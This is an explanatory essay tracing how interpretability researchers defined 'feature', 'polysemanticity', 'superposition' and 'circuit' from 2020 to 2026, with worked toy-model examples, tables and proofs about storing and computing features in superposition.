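1. They adjusted an image step by step to make a neuron fire more strongly, and the result was a picture of curves. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the link is causal.
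2. The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at slightly different angles.
3. The neurons respond as expected to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded as that of the neuron for the next angle grew. Together the family covers all 360 degrees.
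5. The weights leading into a neuron amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. The neurons in later layers that rely on curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. The researchers set all the weights by hand to detect curves, and the new neurons behaved much like the originals.

For the fifth argument, the researchers examined the connections to a curve detector from simpler ones in an earlier layer. Each connection is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. When the two neurons respond to curves at similar angles, the positive weights trace out the shape of the curve. So the later neuron detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Earlier neurons with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Each grid is a simplification that multiplies two steps of the network together and ignores a cut-off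 at zero between them.

The first four arguments concern what makes a neuron respond. A neuron could satisfy all four even if the rest of the network did not use it, which is why the arguments from weights matter. Curve detectors satisfy both sets of arguments. In their case, a property of the input, a direction and a variable in the network's algorithm all correspond to a single neuron, so the example does not require choosing which of the three "feature" means. Olah and colleagues note that the evidence does not rule out a rare second stimulus, and that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

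"Zoom In" also argues that features need not be ones people would guess. Another family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. These neurons confused the researchers at first, but they then realised that the pattern is a good sign of an object's edge when the background is out of focus. The paper's use of "meaningful" therefore includes properties that people can describe only after studying the network.

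### A car spread over dog detectors

The cat-and-car neuron responds to cats and cars separately. Olah and colleagues ruled out a shared feature by generating images that activate the neuron, which showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. Such neurons threatened the second claim as well as the first, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each can stand for 25 possible connections, and one cannot read an algorithm from such weights.

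Olah and colleagues then found an apparent cause of polysemantic neurons. A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. They concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", since the network already had a pure car neuron and then mixed the car feature with others. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still tell which one is present.

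Olah and colleagues first used "superposition" for something a circuit does, and listed it as a circuit motif alongside the "unioning over cases" of their dog-head detectors. The current definition, more features than dimensions, describes a whole layer. The car example doesn't establish it, because a layer can spread a feature over many neurons and still have more dimensions than features. The later idea appears in the essay only in a footnote: a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

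### A field without agreed objects

Olah and colleagues didn't present their vocabulary as settled. They wrote that interpretability had no consensus on what its objects of study are, which methods to use or how to judge results. They compared this to Kuhn's description of sciences that don't yet have a paradigm, and credited the comparison to Tom McGrath of DeepMind. Machine learning researchers wanted benchmarks, and human-computer interaction researchers wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues instead proposed the standards of natural science, by which someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

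They took those standards largely from neuroscience. They argued that their evidence for curve detectors met what they understood to be the field's requirements, and thanked neuroscientists for sharing "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses" in their work. The people they thanked include Bruno Olshausen, the pioneer of sparse coding. They had also presented the ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. Some neuroscientists suggested that the neurons that detect fine detail beside smooth texture might have counterparts in animals, where nobody has yet looked for them. Finding them would be strong evidence for universality, for which the essay had only anecdotal support, such as curve detectors appearing in four different vision networks.

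### 2022: three candidate definitions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah, by then at Anthropic, compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to variables. An instruction such as *y* = *x* + 5 means little until one knows what *x* and *y* stand for. Someone reverse engineering a program must first work out which parts of memory form a variable, then what each variable represents. On this analogy, finding features is arguably the field's central task, because no one can interpret a weight without knowing what it connects.

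The analogy favours defining features as the independent units into which one can break down a network's activations. Olah preferred this to "a property that people can put into words", which leaves out anything humans do not understand. He also rejected the broad definition in the 2020 glossary, under which any function of the input is a feature, because he wanted a definition that would distinguish "car" from "car or cat".

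Eleven weeks later, Elhage and colleagues set out three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature might be any function of the input, or a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote the paper with the last of these in mind. The candidates give different answers in some simple cases:

| Candidate feature | Any function of the input | Understandable to humans | Gets a neuron in a large enough network |
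|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the evidence so far |
| "Car or cat" | Yes | Yes | Presumably not |
| A chemical structure that only a model can recognise | Yes | No | Possibly |
| An accidental pattern that one model learned | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Elhage and colleagues objected that the second definition excludes features people don't yet understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might rely on before chemists understand it. The definition also fails to exclude mixtures such as "car or cat", which people understand perfectly well, though Elhage and colleagues did not mention this problem.

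The definition Elhage and colleagues prefer removes the reference to human understanding but requires that a feature form reliably in large networks. In 2020, universality was a separate claim, and Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive if it was false. The new definition also allows a property represented only by polysemantic neurons today to count as a feature if a bigger model would give it a neuron of its own, but nobody has built that model, so nobody can inspect it.

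They admitted that the definition is slightly circular and advised against committing to any definition too early, citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how mathematicians revise theirs. In a forum question, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, the poster objected that the definition only raises the question of what a large network would dedicate a neuron to. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* says the definition assumes both that "properties of the input" really exist and that a large enough network would represent each one with a single unit. The essay's objection is more serious, because a vague definition can still be used, but this one makes sense only if a contested theory of networks is roughly right.

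For their experiments, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs, each a list of numbers, and stipulated that every number was a feature, so they didn't need to choose a general definition. Because they knew exactly what the features were, which nobody does for a language model, they could say that superposition was the "ground truth" about the small networks they trained and not just a convenient description.

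The paper also set the modern meaning of superposition, which is having more features than dimensions. A layer can meet this definition without having neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues reserve "neuron" for coordinates that the network's design singles out, usually by applying a cut-off to each one. A word embedding has no such neurons, and so no polysemantic ones, but it can have superposition. Applying the definition requires counting features, so any problem with the definition of "feature" affects it too. The 2020 glossary implies that any layer with at least two dimensions has infinitely many features, so every such layer would have superposition and the term would be useless for telling them apart.

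### 2023 and 2024: dictionary entries become features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 dictionary entries on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They supposed that a model builds its more complex meaningful directions from some basic set, and they used "features" both for the directions in that set and for the directions their autoencoders learned. They took no position on whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it suggestive that similar features turned up in different models.

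Bricken and colleagues' choice of method shows that they were still looking for the model's own variables. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of more powerful dictionary learning methods because they worried that those methods might recover features from the activations that the model itself could not access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder works much like a layer of the model, so it should be about as good as that layer at extracting features. If they had wanted only a convenient description, this would have been no reason to choose the weaker method.

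They also loosened the link between superposition and polysemanticity. They had hoped to train models without superposition and so get neurons with one meaning each, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To explain why, they imagined a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model is trained on four kinds of text, A to D, which appear equally often and never together, and each kind has a different next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average error, by the usual measure for language models, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, but its average error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

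Four features and one neuron don't amount to superposition as Bricken and colleagues describe it, because superposition gives each feature its own combination of neurons. This neuron gives A and B exactly the same value, so no later layer could separate them. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also separates the terms in a glossary quoted in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, where he writes that superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, but not the reverse. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They added that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the success of sparse autoencoders doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

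By 2024, the newer use of "feature" had become routine. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. It first introduces features as the meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions, but a few paragraphs later it uses the word for the units of the autoencoder. The largest dictionary has about 34 million features in the second sense. Roughly 65% of them, about 22 million, were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Unless these units respond to something very rare, they are not features in the first sense.

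Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features capture the model's computations. They also found features related to lying and deception, but warned against reading too much into them, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. The order of work changed between 2020 and 2024. Olah and colleagues began with a neuron and argued at length that it should be named after the feature it seemed to detect. With an autoencoder, researchers have millions of features before they have examined any of them. Experiments can test whether retraining the autoencoder produces the same features.

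### Circuits: from weights to tasks to single prompts

*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them, and the definition does not mention a task. The circuit's nodes are neurons or directions in neighbouring layers. The weights are the same for every input, so a circuit in this sense is a permanent part of the network.

In language models, researchers began to define circuits in terms of larger parts. Hanna describes circuit analysis as starting from a model and a task, then isolating the attention heads and multilayer perceptrons responsible for the behaviour, a usage that goes back to Wang and colleagues (2023). Researchers can ask whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient only once they have said what it is for, so defining circuits by task brought in tests by ablation and patching. But attention heads are parts of the model's architecture, and a head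 can belong to a circuit even if nobody knows what it represents. Circuits therefore no longer had to consist of features, and researchers could no longer expect to read a circuit's algorithm from its weights.

Both ideas of a circuit remain in use. The person who asked *What is a circuit?* on a forum had noticed that some people mean a part of the network that ablation shows to be responsible for a task, while others mean a sequence of operations on features. Asked how crisp circuits are in practice, someone replied, "Generally, not crisp." *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* supports this answer. It tests whether six published circuits preserve the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers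 met the criteria to varying degrees.

Dissatisfaction with large parts led back to features, this time from dictionaries. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, rejected heads and neurons as units because they are usually polysemantic. (The word had by now spread from neurons to whole attention heads that do several jobs.) They trained sparse autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model, and rewrote the activations at each point as

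*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

where each *v* is the direction of a dictionary entry, each *f* says how active the entry is, *b* is a constant, and *ε* is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The equation is exact because *ε* makes up the difference. Marks and colleagues could therefore treat dictionary entries as parts of the model, with each *ε* as an extra "error node" that nobody can interpret.

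To find the circuit for making a verb agree with its subject, they compared pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". They estimated how much patching in each node's value from the other phrase would change this preference, and kept the nodes with large effects. They then scored each circuit by ablating everything outside it. A score of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every node ablated.

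Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison is less clear than it looks, because Marks and colleagues call any single coordinate a neuron, even where the network applies no cut-off to it. Elhage and colleagues wouldn't call such coordinates neurons or expect them to mean anything. The result also depended partly on error nodes, and performance collapsed when Marks and colleagues removed those in the residual stream. The circuit they examined most closely, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like do/does", scored only 0.21 with its 86 nodes. It still suggests a sensible method, in which the model identifies whether the subject is singular or plural, detects the start of the clause modifying it, and moves the singular or plural information to the end of that clause.

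Multilayer perceptrons also made circuits hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out that an interpretable direction typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit traced through these neurons is either too large to analyze or fails to separate the network's behavior on one input from its general behavior. They instead traced connections through transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to approximate a multilayer perceptron's output from its input.

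At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing all of a model's multilayer perceptrons with transcoder features that can each affect several later layers. With these replacements, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. For each prompt they studied, the researchers then added error terms so that the outputs matched exactly, and held each attention head's pattern fixed. The resulting model was simple enough to draw as an "attribution graph", whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs.

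The value of each connection in this graph is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight linking it to the later feature. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, for example, give a contribution of 1. If the earlier feature is inactive on another prompt, the contribution is 0 and the connection disappears from the graph, even though the weight is the same. A circuit has thus become a record of what happened on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the weights that hold across prompts, which is closer to the aim of 2020, but found that these were often harder to interpret. They succeeded in one area, the addition of small numbers.

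| | Nodes | Connections | What the circuit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Neurons or directions | Weights between neighbouring layers | Any input |
| Hanna, on language models | Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons | Not part of the definition | One task |
| Marks and colleagues, 2024 | Dictionary entries and errors | Estimated causal effects | One task |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | Transcoder features, tokens, errors and outputs | Activation times weight | One prompt |

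Because the graph holds attention fixed, it does not show why the model attends to particular words. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute their first letters. "National" appears to matter little, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this omission by explaining attention itself in terms of features.

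In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and then to "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because the researchers had grouped related features by hand, and each box in the published diagram is a group. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

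The new kind of circuit spread quickly. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reproduced and extended attribution graphs in a joint project hosted on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' internals.

### Two, four or twenty features

Some researchers have tried to clarify the vocabulary by adding the word "latent". According to a reply in the *What is a circuit?* discussion, early papers failed to distinguish a property of the input from the model's internal representation of it, and people now tend to call the property a "feature" and the representation a "latent". Ameisen and colleagues know this usage but keep "feature" for the units of their transcoders because they think it better captures the units' role in computation, though they concede that it suits the directions of a sparse autoencoder less well. The same dictionary entry may therefore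 be called a feature in one paper and a latent in another. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in models, but say in a footnote that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

The word "feature" is now commonly used in three senses. When researchers have to define it, they tend to call a feature a basic element of the algorithm the network runs. In practice, they often use the word for any noticeable property of the input that a model represents, provided that changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Theorists often just assume that a list of features exists and ask how a network could store it, as Elhage and colleagues did with artificial inputs.

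The sense people give as a definition is the hardest to apply. Even in small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can check every possible input, it has taken several attempts to identify the basic elements. In one network that does addition on a clock face, researchers first showed that a layer behaves as if it multiplies two numbers, but didn't explain how. Researchers later guessed that it approximates two squares and subtracts them, since (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4 = *xy*. When researchers looked more closely, they found that it approximates an integral. The three accounts roughly agree on the layer's output but differ on which variables the network uses.

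A simpler example shows how much depends on the choice of sense. Suppose a network looks at twenty images of red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes, and says which kind of object each one contains. One layer has a variable for colour, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and another for shape, +1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. A red cube then has the activations (1, 1) and a blue egg has (−1, −1). The next layer reads both variables and picks the answer. The layer has a different number of features depending on how one describes it:

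| Description | Number of features | Active for one image of a red cube |
|---|---|---|
| Variables of the algorithm | 2 | Colour and shape |
| Kinds of object | 4 | "Red cube" |
| Individual images | 20 | "This image" |

The network has two features if features are elements of the algorithm. The everyday sense allows two or four, since "red cube" is also a noticeable property, and pushing the activations towards (1, 1) makes the network answer "red cube". Treating each image as its own case gives twenty, and this list still predicts the network's answer on every image it has seen. A theorist could start from any of the three lists. The 2022 definition does not settle which list to use, because a large enough network might dedicate neurons to colours and shapes, to kinds of object, or to single images it has memorised.

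The sparsity penalty can lead a sparse autoencoder to learn the four combinations of colour and shape instead of the two underlying variables. Its values cannot be negative, so it needs separate dictionary entries for red, blue, cube and egg to represent the two variables. A red cube then takes one unit of "red" and one of "cube", for a total of 2. A single entry pointing in the direction of red cubes reconstructs the same activations with a total of only √2, or about 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty. Both dictionaries have four entries and make no errors, but the one with the smaller penalty does not match the variables that the network uses. If the images also differ in small ways, such as how furry or translucent the objects are, a larger dictionary may give each image its own entry.

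Suppose the network is given a purple cube and its activations are (0, 1). The two variables describe this as a cube with no definite colour. In terms of the four kinds, it is equal parts red cube and blue cube, and the list of twenty images is little help. The four kinds may be all a tester needs for images like the original twenty. If the network treats every image of a kind alike, the tester can check only four cases. But to predict what the network will do with the purple cube, the tester has to know how the next layer combines colour and shape.

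## Mathematical models: what superposition and polysemanticity mean when made exact

People who start from different lists of features cannot settle by counting whether a layer has two, four or twenty. A mathematical model avoids this problem by fixing the list in advance, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2022. Most later theory builds on their model. With the list fixed, researchers can define "superposition" and "polysemanticity" exactly and check whether different definitions pick out the same cases, which several in current use do not.

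### The toy model

An input is a list of *n* numbers, *x*, and each number is by stipulation the value of one feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, *I*, which sets how heavily training penalises errors in it. The network squeezes the *n* numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then tries to restore them:

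*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one column for each feature, *w*ᵢ, which is the feature's direction in the hidden layer. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ takes a reading along every feature's direction, *b* adds a constant (the bias) to each reading, and ReLU is the cut-off at zero. Training makes the following sum as small as possible on average:

Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

Without the cut-off, the network keeps the *m* most important features, places them at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the cut-off, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions:

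| How often each feature is zero | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

An even smaller case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. Each feature is present with probability *p* and has the value 1 when present. If the network gives the whole dimension to one feature, it loses the other whenever that one occurs, and the average squared error is *p*. Alternatively, it can store one feature as +1 and the other as −1. The cut-off then removes the negative value that each feature produces in the other's output, so the network makes mistakes only when both features occur and cancel out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory,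 gives the error in this case as 2*p*². Sharing therefore reduces the error whenever *p* is below one half, for example from 0.1 to 0.02 at *p* = 0.1.

With more features, the same trade-off appears in the error on an input where only feature *i* is active, with the value 1:

*I*ᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*w*ⱼ·*w*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

The first term is the error from representing feature *i* badly. The second adds up the false readings on all the other features, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. A negative overlap between two directions adds no interference, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. As the balance between the two terms shifts, the best arrangement changes abruptly, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

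### Five features in two dimensions

A pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Five directions of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, and every bias is −0.309. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and directions two steps apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.809.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, which the bias reduces to 0.69. Each neighbouring feature has a reading of 0.309, which the bias cancels exactly. The other two features have negative readings, so their outputs are zero. Only feature 1 has a nonzero output, so the network recovers the right feature, but with too low a value.

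| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row has the worst errors. Features 1 and 3 nearly cancel each other, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2 is absent, but the other two each contribute 0.309 to it, which leaves an output of 0.31 after the bias. A better decoder would not help, because the hidden layer is at the same point as if feature 2 were active alone with the value 0.62.

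The pentagon therefore works only if features are seldom active together. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, 39% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two. That share falls to 20% when each feature is zero 90% of the time, and to 2% at 99%.

The pair of neighbours in the second row comes out perfectly, so it also matters which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks place correlated features at right angles if there is room and close together if there isn't, while features that rarely occur together tend to end up on opposite sides. The features that share a neuron therefore need not be random, even if a person sees no relation between them. Training can also correct the underestimate in the first row by making the directions longer than 1. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature of value 1 comes out almost exactly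 right, but two neighbours active together each come out above 1.4.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI soon reproduced the main results with their own code. Two of the groups had different names for the same quantity. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's "dimensionality" as

*D*ᵢ = ‖*w*ᵢ‖² / Σ(*ŵ*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

where *ŵ*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature *i* itself. Each feature in the pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5, and the five add up to the two dimensions available. Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), call this "capacity". Shi and colleagues show with one line of algebra that the two are equal. They also list seven different quantities that come up in discussions of capacity, so the shared word is a worse guide than the formulas.

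### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The basic toy model has superposition but, strictly speaking, no polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer has no cut-off to single out one set of axes. When Elhage and colleagues added a cut-off, features began to line up with neurons. Some neurons represented one feature and others several, and neurons that represented several became more common as sparsity rose.

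Polysemantic neurons can also exist without superposition. For example, if two features each start with their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, feature A lies at (0.71, 0.71) and feature B at (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so multiplying each neuron's activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives the exact value of A, regardless of B. If the neurons have a cut-off at zero, adding a constant of 1 to each keeps them positive, and A can still be recovered exactly. Elhage and colleagues saw trained networks avoid an unnecessary cut-off in this way.

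Two theoretical texts explain polysemanticity differently. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and attributes such neurons to the fact that the same point can be described in different coordinates, as in the rotation example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that polysemanticity may be an efficient code for a layer with too few dimensions, which is superposition. It adds that the neurons' axes need not match the feature directions, which is true whether or not the layer is short of dimensions. A set of perpendicular axes can separate all the features if they are only rotated, but not if they are in superposition.

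### Polysemanticity by accident

Lecomte and colleagues describe another cause in *Incidental polysemanticity*. They trained a version of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Each training input had one active feature. A penalty on the hidden activations pushed each feature towards a single neuron, usually the one with the largest initial random weight for that feature.

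Sometimes two features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, start out strongest on the same neuron. If their weights there have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the cut-off at the output separates the features, and both stay. With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are about *n*²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/*m* chance of starting on the same neuron and an even chance of having opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about *n*²/4*m*. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed fairly well with the formula.

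This weakens Olah and colleagues' argument, based on InceptionV1's car neuron, that the network's mixing of features serves a purpose. Each layer starts with its own random weights, so a clean neuron in one layer doesn't show that mixing in the next has a purpose. But the accidental mixing that Lecomte and colleagues describe leaves each feature on one neuron, whereas InceptionV1 spread the car feature over several, so their account doesn't fit that example well either.

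The set-up also makes accidental polysemanticity easy to produce. A commenter on the post predicted that the effect would shrink, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes occurred together in training. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, though this still needed testing. The penalty on activations is not very common in practice, but Lecomte and colleagues report in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

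The cause of polysemanticity would affect how to remove it. One can remove superposition by adding neurons until there are as many neurons as features. Removing accidental overlaps this way takes roughly n² neurons for n features, or about 65,000 neurons for 256 features. It may be easier to copy a polysemantic neuron, add a little noise to each copy and train further, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

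### Three exact definitions

Definitions of superposition also differ on accidental overlap. The usual definition is that there are more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also give a formal test, that the matrix *W*ᵀ*W* cannot be inverted. Shi and colleagues use a third definition, from Prieto and colleagues (2026), in which a set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover all their values to within a stated tolerance.

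The following cases, in which every feature is rare, give a different pattern of answers for each definition:

| Arrangement in two dimensions | Polysemantic neurons? | More features than dimensions? | *W*ᵀ*W* not invertible? | Overlapping and recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one on each neuron | No | No | No | No |
| The same two, rotated by 45° | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two features 60° apart | Yes | No | No | Yes |
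| Two features with opposite signs on one neuron, the other neuron unused | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five features in a pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the definitions agree about the pentagon, the kind of case people usually have in mind. The fourth row is the accidental overlap that Lecomte and colleagues present as an alternative to superposition, but two of the three definitions count it as superposition. Read literally, the formal test even covers a layer that ignores a feature, since a direction of length zero also makes *W*ᵀ*W* impossible to invert. Shi and colleagues address this by adding a separate measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension. A value above 1 corresponds to the ordinary meaning of superposition, which is the meaning used here.

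### What compressed sensing adds

Compressed sensing is the study of how few measurements are enough to reconstruct a list of numbers when most of them are zero. Recovering features from the toy model's hidden layer is the same problem, with *m* measurements of *n* features. If at most *k* features are active at once and the directions are suitable (random ones can be), a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough for exact recovery. The standard method picks the combination of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed *h*.

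In the pentagon, this method fails on features 1 and 3 just as the toy network does. The true values total 2, but feature 2 alone, with the value 0.62, gives the same *h* with a much smaller total. Two dimensions are too few for two active features in this arrangement.

The theory also limits how much superposition to expect. Elhage and colleagues calculate that if every feature is active a fixed fraction of the time, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Although a layer has room for exponentially many directions almost at right angles, adding features also increases the number active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the limit is about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time.

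The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on how its features are decoded. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that this number grows almost with the square of *k* for the simplest decoder, which takes one fixed weighted sum for each feature. Doubling the number of active features therefore almost quadruples the width this decoder needs, while it roughly doubles the width needed by the standard compressed-sensing method. The next layer of a network applies a cut-off to its weighted sums, so it can do more than weighted sums alone, but nobody has found a general formula for the width needed in this case.

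A poor score from a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some property) doesn't show that a layer lacks the feature. In the one-dimensional example, with one feature stored as +1 and the other as −1, the best linear probe explains only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. Adding a cut-off lets the probe explain nearly all of the variation when the features are rare.

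These results all assume that the directions are known. In a trained model, researchers have only the activations and must find the directions too, which is harder. Shi and colleagues describe some guarantees for sparse autoencoders, but these guarantees depend on assumptions about how the activations arise. In an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025), the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if those features are extremely sparse.

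### Storing features and computing with them

A layer stores a feature if a decoder can recover the feature's value. It computes with stored features if it produces something new from them, such as whether two of them are both present. A layer that can store many features in superposition may still be too small to compute with them.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute absolute values. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), the obvious method uses two neurons for each feature, and a network with three features and six neurons learned this method. They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features by the obvious method. When the inputs were sparse, features shared neurons, and the networks computed approximate absolute values for more features than they had neurons.

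They worked out part of how one such network did this. In a simplified version, a neuron receives feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and passes its activation to A's output with a weight of ½ and to B's with a weight of 2. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. Nearly all the interference therefore runs from A to B. A second neuron cancels it by strongly inhibiting B's output when A is positive, and the cut-off then turns the negative total into zero.

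*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) moved from particular networks to general constructions. Its network takes a set of on-or-off features and computes the logical AND of every pair in one layer, using far fewer neurons than pairs when there are enough features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of them are present. The average activation of the neurons connected to both A and B indicates whether both features are present. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but the average is close to correct if few features are active.

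"Large enough" may mean very large. The number of neurons grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, divided by the square of the permitted error. For a million features and an error of 0.1, this is about 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring constant factors. There are only about 500 billion pairs of features, so giving each pair its own neuron would take fewer.

Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), proved that computing with features can take far more neurons than storing them. Their lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a network design must be able to output any chosen list of *d* ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. There are *d*! possible orders, so the weights need about *d* log *d* bits to specify one. Two layers of *m* neurons have *m*² weights between them, so at one bit per weight, a million ANDs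 require *m* to be more than 4,000. By contrast, the number of dimensions needed to store which features are active grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, as long as few are active at once.

The bound applies to designs that can handle every ordering. A network for one fixed task can be much smaller, so the bound does not contradict Hänni and colleagues. The bound also implies that parameters, more than neurons, are the limiting resource. Researchers who count a layer's features to judge what it can do are therefore measuring something different from those who count the functions it can compute, though both may use the term "superposition".

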